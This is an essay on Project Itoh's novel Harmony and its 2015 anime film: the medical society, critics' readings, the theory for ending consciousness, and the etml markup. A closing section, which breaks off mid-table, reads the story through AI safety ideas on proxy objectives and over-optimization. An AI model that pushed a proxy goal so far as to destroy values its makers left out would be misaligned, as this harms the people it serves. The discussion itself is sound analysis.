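# Project Itoh's Harmony: a novel about a perfect health society that switches off consciousness

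## The novel and its health-maximizing society

*Harmony* (ハーモニー, 2008) is a science fiction novel by the Japanese writer Satoshi Itō, who published under the name Project Itoh. He set it in a world rebuilt after a nuclear war, where medical authorities have taken over the work of governments and most adults carry a monitor that prevents disease. The authorities are kind and, by most measures, successful. Tuan Kirie, the narrator, is a health inspector who as a schoolgirl tried to die rather than grow up in this society. Her investigation of a wave of simultaneous suicides leads her back to a friend from her school years. At the end of the book, the friend is dead and a secret technology called the Harmony program ends consciousness in everyone who carries a monitor.

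Itoh was born in Tokyo in October 1974 and worked as a web designer before becoming a novelist. Nicoll (2011), in *Haikasoru 6*, dates the start of his cancer to 2001. His first novel, *Genocidal Organ*, came out in 2007, followed by a video game novelization and *Harmony* in 2008. He worked on *Harmony* during hospital treatment, according to David's Book World's *Project Itoh, Harmony (2008/10)*, and died on 20 March 2009, aged 34. *Harmony* is the last novel he completed; he had written only the beginning of *The Empire of Corpses*, which his friend Toh EnJoe later finished.

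The Tokyo publisher Hayakawa released *Harmony* in Japanese in 2008. Alexander O. Smith's English translation followed in July 2010 from Haikasoru, Viz Media's imprint for Japanese science fiction. Some English-language pages date the original to 2009, but the bibliography in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Itō Keikaku* correctly gives 2008. In 2009 the novel won both of Japan's main science fiction prizes, the Nihon SF Taisho, awarded by the country's science fiction writers, and the Seiun, voted on by fans. On 22 April 2011 the translation received a special citation at the Philip K. Dick Award ceremony, where Mark Hodder won the main prize. Some writers call this the 2010 award because it covers paperbacks from the previous year, while Locus' *2011 Philip K. Dick Award Winner Announced* (2011) uses the year of the ceremony. In 2014 a poll by Hayakawa's *S-F Magazine* ranked *Harmony*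 first among all Japanese science fiction novels.

### How the society works

The events of the novel follow from the Maelstrom, a period of nuclear war, social collapse and disease. From the text, Nicoll counts ten million dead in North America alone, and he thinks most of them died during the United States' internal conflict. Radiation gave many of the survivors cancer, and the mutations it caused in China and Africa released many unknown viruses. Taillandier, in *Coping with Disaster through Technology*, places the book in the same future history as *Genocidal Organ*, whose hero finally spreads a pattern of language that drives Americans to massacre one another. The survivors had good reason to put doctors in charge, and Itoh never makes that choice look stupid.

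The authorities they created are called admedistrations. Smith's English word joins "medical" to "administration". Itoh's Japanese coinage, 生府, combines the characters for "life" and "government" and sounds exactly like the everyday word for government, *seifu*. In principle, an admedistration is a community of people who have agreed on one system of medicine, but Nicoll, judging by how admedistrations behave, finds them openly undemocratic and run from the top. Only a few old-style nation-states survive alongside them.

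The society's ethic is lifeism, which makes preserving health the community's highest duty. It treats each person's life as a public resource, so nobody's body is entirely their own. David's Book World compares drinking or smoking in this society to vandalising public property.

WatchMe puts this ethic into daily practice. On reaching adulthood, each person receives "medicules", medical particles that monitor the body from inside and report to health servers. The servers are linked to a medcare unit in the home, which can synthesize whatever substance the body needs. If a virus gets in or a hormone level drifts, the system detects it and supplies a remedy, so people under an admedistration almost never fall ill. It also prescribes what they eat, when they eat and how they exercise. Children do not have WatchMe, and the plot depends on this gap.

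A social assessment score regulates conduct. Adults wear contact lenses that overlay information on what they see, including the score of everyone they meet. Citizens constantly rate one another, and these ratings contribute to the score. Men and women are expected to keep to a standard build, and a departure from it is visible at once and soon lowers the score. Taillandier argues that the scores spare the admedistrations from having to enforce a constraining law, because neighbours regulate one another's behaviour by being considerate.

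It is less clear how much the law enforces this consideration. Savaedi and Alavi Nia (2021), in *&lt;null&gt; me &lt;null&gt;*, write that alcohol, tobacco and anything else that harms physical or mental health are illegal and that the authorities prosecute offenders. Nicoll also describes smoking and drinking as illegal, with coffee apparently next to be banned. But when Tuan's superiors discover her drinking and smoking, they punish her by sending her back to polite company in Japan, which she hates.

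The system controls more than people's bodies. In Complete Review's *Harmony*, M. A. Orthofer describes how software redacts from works of art whatever might upset each viewer. io9's *In “Harmony,” perfect health is the ultimate horror* adds that food is bland because strong flavours might agitate people, and observes that those in power have stretched the meaning of "health" until it justifies censorship. Privacy is considered slightly indecent, since a person with nothing wrong is assumed to have nothing to hide.

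In exchange, disease has almost disappeared, and most people are glad of the bargain. Nicoll stresses that only a minority within the admedistrations is unhappy. Suicide persists, although Savaedi and Alavi Nia credit the medical government with eradicating both suicide and crime. A broadcast later in the book mentions the rising suicide rate as something every listener has heard about.

Not everyone lives this way. Nicoll puts the share of humanity outside the admedistrations at about 20 percent, while Savaedi and Alavi Nia put it at 30. The figures may differ because they cover different groups. Savaedi and Alavi Nia say that 70 percent of people carry WatchMe and seem to treat everyone else as an outsider, but children inside the admedistrations don't carry WatchMe either, so the true share of outsiders should be below 30 percent. The world's last battlefields are also outside the admedistrations.

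### The pact and DummyMe

Tuan, Miach Mihie and Cian Reikado are schoolgirls in Japan when the story starts. Tuan's father, Nuada, invented WatchMe. Miach, the group's leader, is clever and charismatic, and knows a good deal about a past her society is ashamed of. She objects that as adults they will become an asset that others look after. The girls draw up a declaration that lists the parts of their bodies and ends "These things are ours". While they are still free of WatchMe, they make a suicide pact to put their bodies beyond the community's reach. Tuan and Cian survive and believe for years that Miach died, but Nuada had rescued her for reasons related to her origins and the Harmony program.

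At twenty-eight, Tuan works for the Helix Inspection Agency, part of the World Health Organization, whose agents Itoh calls "the elite soldiers of lifeism". She took the job because it sends her to places where no admedistration rules. There she trades medical technology for cigars and wine. To enjoy them she relies on DummyMe, a program inside WatchMe that sends the servers false data showing her in perfect health.

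Taillandier reads DummyMe through Jean-Paul Sartre's example of the café waiter, who plays his role a little too perfectly because he would rather not remember that he is free to leave. Sartre calls this self-deception. Taillandier notes that deception has the opposite role in *Harmony*, where the citizen who gives false readings is refusing to become a perfect component. This reading seems right but limited, because Tuan's freedom consists of private pleasures that depend on her privileged post in the system she despises, and it does nothing for anyone else. She more or less knows this, and her narration is sour and guilty from early on, largely because she has outlived Miach.

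### What kind of power this is

Savaedi and Alavi Nia have the most developed theory of how this society rules. They draw on the philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy, who coined the term "algorithmic governmentality". "Governmentality" is Michel Foucault's word for the ways authorities steer people's conduct, mostly without giving orders. In the liberal societies Foucault had in mind, authorities teach people to take responsibility for their health, to measure themselves and to want to improve. Rouvroy argues that computers make this teaching unnecessary. A system collects the traces that people leave, searches them for correlations, and uses the resulting profiles to predict behaviour and act on it in advance, without persuading anyone. It works with fragments of people and statistical types built from those fragments, and bypasses the individuals who might have reasons or object.

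Much of the novel fits Rouvroy's account. "When children become adults, they become data," Tuan remarks early on, and Miach describes the medicules as informers that hand people's bodies over to well-meaning bureaucrats. WatchMe can correct the body's chemistry without asking its owner, and the art filters remove distressing images before they can upset anyone. In both cases the system gets its result without involving the person's judgement, as Rouvroy describes.

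The theory leaves out the part of the society the girls find hardest to bear. A public score works because people look at it, care about it and change what they do, so it would have no effect on someone who could not feel ashamed of it. In the bioethics paper *Should We Aim to Create a Perfect Healthy Utopia*, Asai and colleagues emphasise that citizens have to control themselves strictly, disclose their health information to the public and keep proving that they are healthy. This fits Foucault's older picture of people working on themselves. Savaedi and Alavi Nia nearly concede the point when they say that the novel's society is not far removed from a neoliberal one. They also quote Tuan saying that WatchMe leaves no place where "the eyes of our gods could not see", which shows that she feels watched. They still distinguish the two kinds of society because the admedistrations ignore class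 and gender and level everyone to one standard of health. But social pressure also levels people, as it does in schools without any algorithm.

Itoh's society is probably better described as a combination of two kinds of rule, medicine and manners. Servers look after a citizen's body with less and less participation from her, but manners still require her to spend her days being grateful, presentable and considerate. The book's tension comes from this combination, which a theory of data profiles alone cannot explain.

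Writing for the Pacific Legal Foundation, an American law firm that litigates for individual liberty, Brian T. Hodges reads *Harmony* more simply, as a cautionary tale of individuality against government control. He sees Miach as the girl who discovers freedom in a culture of "medical correctness". The novel supports this reading, since privacy has gone, the body has become public property, and Itoh clearly satirizes paternalism. *Biopolitics and the Politics of Death in Project Itoh's Genocidal Organ* (Yang, 2021) also treats Itoh's two novels as dystopias about government power and personal freedom, and connects them with the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

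Hodges, however, rests much of his case on one long quotation that gives it little support. It is a speech telling the public that words of kindness are crushing them. The speaker says of the rules that bind them, "This is not written anywhere. It is not the law," which fits poorly with a story about government control. Worlds Without End's *Harmony* page reprints the whole scene, which shows that the speech is a terrorist broadcast from the group behind the mass suicides. A few lines after Hodges stops quoting, the speaker orders every listener to kill somebody within a week, to prove "that other people don't matter", or else die. Itoh gave the book's most eloquent defence of the individual to people who are using it to start a massacre. The complaint may still be valid, and Tuan recognises in it what Miach used to say at school. But the passage can't be treated as the author's own verdict,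 especially since Miach, who leads the group, wants to get rid of the individual self.

Other critics see the danger more in care itself than in the state. A reviewer for Strange Horizons pairs *Harmony* with Juli Zeh's *The Method*, a 2009 German novel, as dystopias about how excessive care can become totalitarian. Asai and colleagues conclude that a perfectly healthy society would not be worth the loss of freedom, privacy, vivid feeling and dignity that the novel depicts. They suggest moderation in everything as a better rule for future healthcare.

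Most reviewers mention Itoh's illness. io9 says it gives the book "a weird darkness". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls it "tempting" to read the story as an allegory of his cancer, which is suitably cautious. Taillandier argues more specifically that Itoh was facing his own death when transhumanists had begun to speak of death as one more disease to cure, and that he put that ambition at the centre of his imagined society. In an acceptance speech that Viz Media published, Itoh's father said he believed his son had sensed something amiss in modern society and wanted to give people some kind of hope. He also said he had found the novel hard to face and had skimmed it until he reached the acknowledgments, so his speech is better evidence about his son than about the text. Itoh's illness makes it less surprising that he wrote so knowingly about medical kindness, both how much a patient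 needs it and how it feels to receive it for years, but it doesn't settle whether the admedistrations are wrong.

Raz Greenberg (2016), in *Project Itoh*, looks for corruption under the society's pleasant surface and finds none. He complains that readers learn about this world mostly from characters who lecture one another, and concludes that it is terrible only "because some spoiled girl thinks it's not good enough". The critic Adam Roberts, in a comment that StoryBundle reprints, likewise calls the heroines "without-cause rebels who want to smoke, drink and self-harm", though he thinks the final twist upsets the reader's sympathies to good effect. Greenberg is right that the admedistrations hide no villainy, and if they did, the remedy would be better administrators. The remaining problem is that some people are unhappy, and a well-run, generous society has no way to help them except by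 managing them more closely. Their unhappiness can look like a small grievance beside the Maelstrom, and for most of the book Tuan cannot say why it should count for more. Miach can, but Itoh withholds her reasons until late in the story, and they have little to do with being spoiled.

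## How the story argues for switching off consciousness

Miach's reasons rest on a theory of how minds work. Tuan learns it in pieces during her investigation, from scientists who knew her father's research and finally from Nuada and Miach. The full theory has five premises.

1. Many desires compete inside the brain, and what a person does depends on which of them wins. Itoh locates the contest in the midbrain. Savaedi and Alavi Nia quote a line about Nuada's research group "controlling the feedback web in the midbrain with medicules".
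2. The desires conflict because of hyperbolic discounting, which means valuing rewards so steeply by nearness that a preference can reverse as a smaller, sooner reward comes close. The habit was once useful. In a passage that Taillandier quotes, an animal that waits for a future reward loses the food in front of it to a rival, and dies.
3. Consciousness settles the conflict. It is a tool for survival, and so are feelings. Tuan reflects that people "only experienced sadness and joy because they benefited our survival".
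4. A tool suits particular surroundings. Where life is stable and medicine supplies every need, the right choice can be obvious every time, provided that someone also adjusts the midbrain so that a person's desires agree.
5. A mind for which the right choice is always obvious has no conflict left to settle, so it can do without consciousness.

### Why a person's preferences reverse

Experimenters have repeatedly found hyperbolic discounting in people and other animals. It can set a person against themselves by making their preference between two rewards depend on how far away both rewards are. Suppose the value of a reward is its amount divided by one plus the number of days until it arrives, and someone can have 50 now or 100 in three days. The 50 is worth 50 and the 100 is worth 100/4, or 25, so they take the 50. If both rewards are ten days further away, the 50 is worth 50/11, or about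 4.5, and the 100 is worth 100/14, or about 7.1, so they prefer to wait for the 100.

Exponential discounting, the standard assumption about rational choice, takes off the same percentage for every day of delay. It gives no such reversal:

| How the person discounts | When the 50 arrives | Value of the 50 | Value of the 100, three days later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolically | today | 50 | 25 | 50 |
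| Hyperbolically | in ten days | 4.5 | 7.1 | 100 |
| Exponentially, 10% a day | today | 50 | 72.9 | 100 |
| Exponentially, 10% a day | in ten days | 17.4 | 25.4 | 100 |
| Exponentially, 30% a day | today | 50 | 34.3 | 50 |
| Exponentially, 30% a day | in ten days | 1.4 | 1.0 | 50 |

If *d* is the fraction of value that survives each day, the 100 is always worth 2*d*³ times as much as the 50. The wait that the two rewards share cancels out, so a patient person always prefers the 100 and an impatient one always prefers the 50, however far away the rewards are. The hyperbolic discounter plans to wait for the 100 until the 50 is two days away, when both rewards are worth about 16.7. After that the person wants the 50, although they have learned nothing new.

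In *Breakdown of will*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie (2001) bases an account of the whole person on this curve. He argues that, because preferences keep reversing, a person is less like a single executive than a population of competing interests that bargain with one another over time. Willpower comes from this bargaining. If someone deciding whether to resist a drink treats today's choice as a precedent for tomorrow's, more is at stake than that one drink.

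This is so close to Itoh's first three premises that he may well have read the book or an account of it, but the resemblance isn't enough to call it his source.

 

Taillandier explains the novel's "hyperbolic value system" without mentioning Ainslie. By 2008 the hyperbolic curve was familiar to psychologists and economists, so Itoh could have come across it in many places.

A year after the novel, Ainslie (2009) wrote in *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure* that foresight and hyperbolic discounting are enough to explain how people learn higher mental processes. This sounds much like Itoh's premise that discounting gives rise to consciousness, but Ainslie's subject is self-control, and a theory of how people learn self-control doesn't explain why having it should feel like something. Itoh himself added the idea that ending the inner conflict would also end the self.

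The hyperbolic curve also explains less inner conflict than Itoh's argument needs. A person who discounted exponentially would never plan to wait for a larger reward and then take a smaller one early, but could still be torn between sitting with a sick friend and sleeping, or be unsure which of two treatments would work. Exponential discounting wouldn't reconcile people with one another either, since two people with consistent preferences can want the same house. So besides curing impatience, the Harmony program has to make each person want what suits society, and somebody has to decide what that is.

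### The people in Chechnya

In the novel, a small, isolated ethnic group in Chechnya shows that people can live without consciousness. Taillandier reports that its members lack consciousness from birth because of a recessive trait, which shows only in children who inherit it from both parents. Nicoll writes that they conform easily, cannot be unhappy, are mostly peaceful and mimic much of what self-aware people do. He remarks that someone traumatized by the Maelstrom could find much to admire in them.

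Miach comes from this group. After the Maelstrom, Russian soldiers took her to a camp and kept her as a sex slave while she was still a child, and there she developed an "I". Nuada tells Tuan that Miach's brain "needed a consciousness with a hyperbolic value system" to withstand the daily terror. After her rescue, she grew up in Japan, where, he says, "her newfound simulated consciousness despaired and chose death".

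This changes the meaning of the schoolgirls' pact. When Miach declared that her body was her own, she had had a self for only part of her life, and abuse had forced it on her. She later tells Tuan that she knew how barbaric people could be and how broken they became when they tried to repress it. Japanese society expected her to regulate herself, even while people all around her were killing themselves. As a girl she wanted to escape that society, but as an adult she decides that the problem is having a self that society must restrain, and she sets out to cure the world of "its 'me's and 'I's".

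Taillandier and Nicoll both say that Miach began life without consciousness. Savaedi and Alavi Nia instead write that Nuada destroyed her consciousness, installed "a heavenly image of living without will" in her mind and then revived her, so that she later follows his rules rather than her own will. If so, her argument would be little more than a result of his experiment.

The passages that Taillandier quotes from the novel support his version and Nicoll's. Nuada attributes Miach's consciousness to the camp, and she herself describes it awakening there. Nuada's team did experiment on her later, after he saved her from the suicide pact and moved her to his research centre in Baghdad. They switched her consciousness off, and she went on living normally. When they switched it on again, she remembered only a joyful place that she longed for. The researchers concluded that people do not need will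 or consciousness. Savaedi and Alavi Nia report that reasoning themselves, but it makes no sense if Nuada had planted the memory, because he would have been treating his own invention as a finding. They also quote no line in which he implants anything. Miach's longing is better explained by a state she had really been in.

How Miach became conscious is still the weakest part of the theory. Taillandier complains that Itoh "does not provide much of an explanation" of why trauma should produce consciousness. He wonders whether consciousness let her hate the soldiers and so strengthened her will to survive, or whether without it she would have chosen suicide over endless pain. The second suggestion fits badly with Nuada's statement that the new consciousness chose death.

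A reader can fill the gap using the five premises. If a mind manages without consciousness as long as the right choice is obvious, it may need consciousness when every available choice is terrible. Itoh doesn't say this, though, and it leaves the inherited trait unexplained. If the group lacks whatever consciousness requires, a brain from that group should not be able to produce it under pressure. Nuada's word "simulated" may be an attempt to avoid this difficulty, but a simulation that can despair and want to die is hard to distinguish from a real consciousness.

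### Nuada's group and the Harmony program

Nuada belongs to the Next-Gen Human Behavior Monitoring Group, which has secretly watched over humanity since the Maelstrom. The public believes that medicules cannot enter the brain. Nuada admits to Tuan that his group deliberately spread this belief, because nobody likes the idea of others tampering with their brain. In fact, everyone with WatchMe already carries what is needed to end their consciousness.

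The group has known how to do this for decades. Nicoll explains that its members hold back because they fear the death of individuality somewhat more than they fear chaos. They keep the Harmony program in reserve, in case humanity returns to its old violence. Miach has to force them to use it, which counts against Savaedi and Alavi Nia's description of its use as "the ultimate goal of the admedistrative society".

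The Chechen group makes this a strange plan for an emergency. Nicoll notes that the group was "not very good at dealing with unusual stresses", and he expects the weakness to hurt the people in charge eventually. A return to chaos would be the kind of situation in which people without consciousness had done worst. Nuada could answer that other people's violence overwhelmed the group, and that the program would leave few people capable of such violence. But everyone without WatchMe would remain conscious, and a new disease or a failed harvest could also hit a peaceful society. The fourth premise holds only while the surroundings stay stable, which nobody in Nuada's group can guarantee. Miach's childhood also suggests that a severe enough shock could bring consciousness back.

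### The suicides and Tuan's choice

Miach forms her own faction, which wants to run the program at once. Its first attack comes while Tuan is having lunch with Cian, who kills herself at the table. According to Nicoll, nearly 7,000 people try to kill themselves at the same moment, and almost 3,000 die. Miach reaches them through WatchMe. Nicoll says the technique alters how a person decides, so that suicide becomes more attractive than any other option.

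The attack therefore also demonstrates the theory. If desires compete and the strongest wins, whoever can set their strengths can make a person do anything, including something that none of their own desires would have chosen. The victims presumably felt that they were deciding. The attack supports Miach's claim that choice is a mechanism, but it also works against her argument by showing what a small group can do once it controls that mechanism.

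Miach then broadcasts an ultimatum to kill or die, aiming to create so much fear and violence that Nuada's group will run the program. Nicoll points out that Miach is treating the group as she treated the victims. Its members have weighed chaos against the end of individuality, and she increases the chaos to sway their decision.

Tuan follows the trail to Baghdad, where Nuada explains the program and defends the experiments. Vashlov, an accomplice of Miach's, kills him. Tuan goes on to Chechnya and finds Miach, who tells her that people "should give up being conscious". Tuan kills her, the Harmony program runs, and Tuan's consciousness ends with everyone else's.

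Critics differ over how much of this outcome Tuan chooses. Savaedi and Alavi Nia write that she "cannot" prevent it, while Taillandier describes a conscious decision not to stop it. Both agree that she kills Miach to avenge Cian and her father. Taillandier adds that her revenge is to let Miach's world come about and deny Miach a place in it. This reading explains the killing better, because the punishment works only if Tuan expects the program to run and accepts that it will. She accepts it without being converted to Miach's view. Taillandier calls her decision ambiguous, neither a surrender nor a militant act. It responds more to a private injury than to Miach's argument, which nobody in the story refutes before the program runs.

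### Two meanings of "consciousness"

Miach's conclusion depends on an ambiguity in the word "consciousness". It can mean deliberation, in which a self weighs its options, knows that it is doing so and says "I". It can also mean experience, such as feeling pain or tasting coffee. A person absorbed in music may stop deliberating for several minutes and still hear the music. The five premises concern deliberation. If they are right, a mind without conflict would not need a self to make choices, but they don't imply that it would stop having experiences.

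Several passages suggest that only deliberation ends. Nuada tells Tuan that people would go on shopping, eating and enjoying entertainment, and that "you merely no longer have to make decisions". Enjoyment normally involves feeling something. Miach's memory of a joyful place also suggests that feeling continues, since it would be strange to long for joy that nobody felt. The epilogue lists what has gone from the world as wondering, choices and decisions, which are all parts of deliberation.

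Other passages suggest that experience ends as well. Étaín, a neuromedical researcher, tells Tuan that "reality and consciousness are the same thing", because people can accept only the reality that reaches their consciousness. On that view, a person who loses consciousness also loses reality. The epilogue compares people's tears and anger after the change to a robot's mimicry and says that everyone has lost their "inward minds". Taillandier sees a parallel between Miach's death and Tuan's last conscious moments, in which Tuan can no longer tell where her body stops and the cold air begins.

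The comparison with a robot is the hardest passage to explain away, and it probably favours the reading that the program ends experience altogether. If so, the program does far more than Miach's argument justifies, because she gives reasons only for removing the part of the mind that settles conflicts between desires. Critics easily overlook this gap because they use the same words for that part of the mind and for experience as a whole. Taillandier, for example, writes that the program annihilates "self-consciousness" in one place and describes people without "consciousness" in another.

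Miach's memory doesn't settle the question either. She is the only character known to have lived in both states, so her testimony matters a great deal. If she felt joy before she had a self, then experience can exist without one, and the robot comparison is wrong about people like her. If she felt nothing, her consciousness supplied the joy afterwards, as a person may call a dreamless sleep delicious on waking. She would then have evidence only that the state was free of pain, not that it was blissful.

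Itoh gave another view of consciousness in a short piece he wrote for a magazine in December 2008, the year the novel was published. *伊藤計劃 葬送* (2025), a Japanese essay on his work and posthumous reputation, describes how the piece starts from the question of why people have children and concludes that consciousness, or the soul, exists to tell stories. He suggests there that people want children to preserve themselves as a story in somebody else. A storyteller still has work to do after every conflict is settled, because someone who always knows what to do may still want to tell another person what happened. Miach's theory leaves out this use of a self, although she comes close to the subject near the end, when she asks Tuan why people write things and Tuan answers, "Because words remain."

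## How the book and the 2015 film tell the ending

The words that remain after the Harmony program has run are the novel itself. Itoh marked up its text in etml, or Emotion-in-Text Markup Language, a code he invented on the model of the markup behind web pages. On a web page, a pair of tags around a phrase can make a browser show it in bold. Both tags stand in angle brackets, and the closing one adds a slash. In *Harmony*, such tags enclose parts of Tuan's narration. Near the start is a block labelled as a "calculation", with these two lines:

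```
<pls: The Story of a Failure>
<pls: The Story of a Defector>
```

The next line is `<eql: In other words, me.>` "Pls" and "eql" seem to stand for "plus" and "equals", so Tuan is apparently introducing herself as the result of a sum.

Savaedi and Alavi Nia write that the code generally expresses the narrator's inner feelings, but Itoh also uses it for lists and factual explanations, such as a textbook passage about the cancers and viruses of the Maelstrom. Taillandier notes that the code opens and closes each of the five parts, and compares its lists and explanations to the pop-up windows in role-playing games.

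The epilogue explains why the text contains emotion tags. Its narrator speaks from the world after the change, and the book turns out to be a record made for readers who no longer have a self. Someone without feelings could still learn from a tag that a passage is angry, much as a browser can show bold type without understanding emphasis. Savaedi and Alavi Nia suggest that Tuan invented the markup language to write her own declaration, but she can't have added all the tags, because some come after her consciousness has ended.

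Tuan's name suits a story told to later generations. Taillandier traces it to Tuan mac Cairill, who in Irish legend survives a plague, is transformed several times and is reborn as a human so that he can recite Ireland's early history.

### The last pages

Tuan's narration stops in the middle of a word. She has just watched Miach's consciousness fade through "that simple, ancient mechanism known as death". She feels cold on her cheeks and says, "Good bye, m—". The next page has `<null> me </null>`. In programming, "null" marks a place that could hold a value but doesn't, so the tag leaves "me" visible but marks it as referring to nothing.

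The farewell seems to appear again later, this time complete. Savaedi and Alavi Nia quote the words "Goodbye, me. Goodbye, soul" and attribute them to Tuan. But they cite the same page for "I am a part of the system, as you are part of the system", which Taillandier places in the epilogue, eight pages after Tuan breaks off. If their page reference is right, the epilogue's narrator finishes the sentence that Tuan could not. It is hard to tell whether the narrator does this out of tenderness or only for tidiness, as software closes a tag left open.

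The epilogue presents the change as a religious event. Angels sing the hymn of Harmony and use their wings to touch everyone who has WatchMe. Will and consciousness disappear, leaving "Something very close to heaven". "Hallelujah!" then appears five times inside a music tag that gives the title of Handel's oratorio *Messiah* and an identification number. The number makes the passage chilling because it presents the chorus as a stored file when no one is conscious to rejoice.

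Taillandier explains this heaven through Sartre, who thought that people long for the security of a fixed nature, like an object's, without giving up a free consciousness. Sartre held that this combination is impossible and that people have traditionally called it God. The people in the epilogue have the fixed nature but only the outward signs of consciousness, as when they "cried as though they were sad".

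The novel ends with angels, which is odd for a book about medicules and midbrains. Taillandier, following the critic Akira Okawada, points to Itoh's blog, where Itoh wrote that an incurable disease forces people to face death on a mythical level as well as a biological one. That remark explains the angels better than anything in the plot does.

### Whether the record keeps a trace of a self

Taillandier finds a contradiction in the epilogue. The words "I" and "you" should mean nothing to the people who made the record, yet its narrator uses both and offers to "tell you about what happened". Taillandier takes this as a sign that somebody still intends to reach a reader.

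The pronouns in that offer are weak evidence, because the English translator added them to Itoh's *hanashi wo shiyō*, which has none. Taillandier knows this and relies on the verb instead. It is in the volitional form, which speakers use to propose something or to say what they intend to do, so the phrase is close to "let's talk" or "I'll tell a story". Even without pronouns, then, the phrase still seems to express a will to address someone.

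If the narrator's use of the verb is only imitation, so is the epilogue's statement that everyone has lost their "inward minds." People who cry without sadness can also use a verb without intending anything, and its ending would then show only that the narrator has learned Japanese. But a narrator who merely imitates conscious speech cannot have looked inward and found nothing there, so readers have no better authority for the complete loss of the self than for its survival.

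Taillandier's theory of language makes his own position harder to defend. Following the philosopher Giorgio Agamben, he argues that language depends on a wish to mean something, and that the people of the epilogue have lost language along with consciousness. Yet they have written a grammatical and rather eloquent text. Either such writing needs no wish behind it, in which case the verb is not evidence of a surviving trace, or it does need one, and far more than a trace has survived.

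Itoh's intention is the only one readers can be sure of. When he wrote the offer to tell a story, he was addressing people who do have selves and thinking about what a listener must bring to a story.

### Itoh on people as stories

In his essay 人という物語 ("The human as story"), published in the magazine *WALK* on 1 December 2008, Itoh concludes that consciousness exists to tell stories. According to *伊藤計劃 葬送*, he also writes there that a person can live on as a story in somebody else's body and, through many retellings, become part of the fiction that shapes other people. He ends by offering himself to the reader as "the fiction called me", saying he wants to live in the reader's body and be passed on by the reader's mouth. In an interview he put the idea more harshly, saying that a story can exist only as a parasite on someone.

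*伊藤計劃 葬送* connects this wish with *Harmony*, where people become text after they lose consciousness. Tuan gets roughly what Itoh wanted for himself, since her story outlives her and reaches other people. But if consciousness exists to tell stories, her new readers can only store and repeat the record, because they have no self for it to become part of. Only a reader outside the novel can make it part of a self. The essay therefore supports a modest version of Taillandier's idea, in which the record doesn't preserve a living "I" but can still give a conscious reader the story of one.

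### The film

Michael Arias and Takashi Nakamura directed the anime film for Studio 4°C, from a screenplay by Koji Yamamoto. The 119-minute film opened in Japan on 13 November 2015, the second of three based on Itoh's novels. Arias, an American who works in Japan, had already spent a year trying to make a live-action *Harmony*. He told Matthijs, in *Michael Arias*, that months into preparation the anime still had no finished script or character designs. Nakamura joined him at that stage in "kind of a shotgun marriage". Nakamura concentrated on the characters and animation, and Arias on the digital effects and screen graphics.

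Arias had hoped for something "very dark and less expositional" (UK Anime Network, *A career in Harmony*, 2016). He said at a London screening that he had once wanted the film to be almost wordless (Hugh David, *Harmony*, 2016). The directors cut many of Itoh's digressions, which put more emphasis on the search for Miach, but a lot of talk remained. Arias told Osmond that he saw the film partly as a way of documenting an underappreciated book (*Behind the Arias*, 2016), which may be why he and Nakamura stayed so close to it.

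Critics disagreed about the film. Serdar Yegulalp, who compares both versions for the review site Ganriki, calls it "static and talky". He argues that long speeches can work in a book because readers form their own images, while a film has to keep showing something. The blog Wrong Every Time calls the film "basically terrible from start to finish" and describes its ideas as a teenager's take on neuroscience. The animation historian Charles Solomon, in Animation Scoop, finds it "profoundly unsettling but intriguing". The quiet scenes impressed David most, though he was writing for the UK distributor's blog.

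The markup works less well in the film, which shows it on title cards between scenes. Ganriki considers these the film's weakest visual element. In the novel, the tags are part of the same text as Tuan's narration, so the epilogue can change what readers think they have been reading. The title cards can show the code, but the scenes around them still look like ordinary scenes.

A better equivalent may be the shots through Tuan's eyes, in which data appears over everyone and everything she sees. Arias said that he and Nakamura used first-person shots to make viewers uncomfortable. In these shots the audience sees people already labelled, much as etml labels feelings. The shots also suit the city, whose soft pink buildings come from the novel. Arias told Matthijs that the colour expresses the idea of a society that "kills with kindness".

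The film makes the bond between Tuan and Miach openly physical. Eric P (2016), in *Harmony Anime (ハーモニー) (English) Guest Review by Eric P*, writes that Miach draws Tuan into her beliefs through "physical intimacy and affection", and leaves open whether Miach is taking advantage of Tuan. Ganriki complains that their scenes have the gauzy look of earlier anime about schoolgirl romance, but concedes that the novel presents the relationship similarly. The directors therefore seem to have strengthened something already in the book.

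In the novel, Tuan kills Miach for revenge. In Eric P's account of the film, Miach makes a final offer and Tuan responds with one last free decision, "a personal act of selfishness", as the true connection between the two women emerges. He doesn't mention revenge. This is only one viewer's description, but it suggests that Tuan acts more from attachment to Miach than from grief for the people Miach has killed. He also describes the girls' suicide pact as an act of selfishness. In his reading, Tuan therefore ends as she began, by putting herself before a society that asks everyone to be considerate, although her revenge in the novel is just as private a motive.

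The novel and the film both leave open whether peace is worth the loss of the self. When Matthijs asked whether the film does this on purpose, Arias said that it does, and that the novel does too. He wondered whether Itoh, while ill, had sometimes wished to "give himself over to the collective mind". Itoh's essay suggests that he wanted other people to carry him on as himself, whereas a person who joins a collective mind loses their individuality. *伊藤計劃 葬送* reports that his mother recalled him asking people to remember him always.

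The end of consciousness is hard to film because it changes nothing a camera can see. Itoh can write that people cried "as though" they were sad, but a shot of a crying face can't convey that qualification. According to Ganriki's review, the directors suggest the change through abstraction and leave human beings out of the last shots, which the review calls "all the more cold-blooded and unnerving". The solution is elegant, but it alters the horror, because an empty world looks as if everyone has died, while in Itoh's epilogue everyone is still alive.

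## Over-optimized welfare and value lock-in as readings of the story

In Itoh's epilogue, everyone is alive, healthy and calm, but there may be no one left who is conscious. AI safety researchers worry about similar outcomes, in which a system delivers what its makers asked for but destroys something they never thought to ask for. They don't seem to have written about *Harmony* by name. Among the novel's critics, Savaedi and Alavi Nia come closest to this concern when they say that the novel anticipates the algorithmic systems used against Covid-19, but they discuss government by data rather than machines that pursue goals. An AI safety reading therefore has to borrow its concepts, mostly from works published after Itoh's death.

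### Health as a proxy objective

According to Nicoll, the admedistrations regulate health, employment and even hobbies to maximize lifespan and socially responsible productivity. Both are proxy objectives, measurable targets that people pursue in place of what they want, which here is presumably a good life. Health was an excellent proxy just after the Maelstrom, because someone dying of cancer or an unknown virus has little chance of a good life. Once nearly everyone is well, further gains require sacrificing other things, in this case food, art and privacy.

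The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general danger in *Of Myths and Moonshine* (2014), a short comment for the website Edge. When an objective includes only some of an outcome's variables, a system that optimizes it will often push the others to extreme values, even without any hostility. The omitted variables have no weight in the objective, so the system will give up any amount of them for the slightest gain in a variable that does. The result is over-optimization, in which a system pushes a proxy so far that it damages or destroys what the proxy leaves out.

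The scores below are invented, but they show how this could lead from ordinary medicine to the Harmony program.

| Arrangement (invented scores) | Health and calm | Conscious life | Sum |
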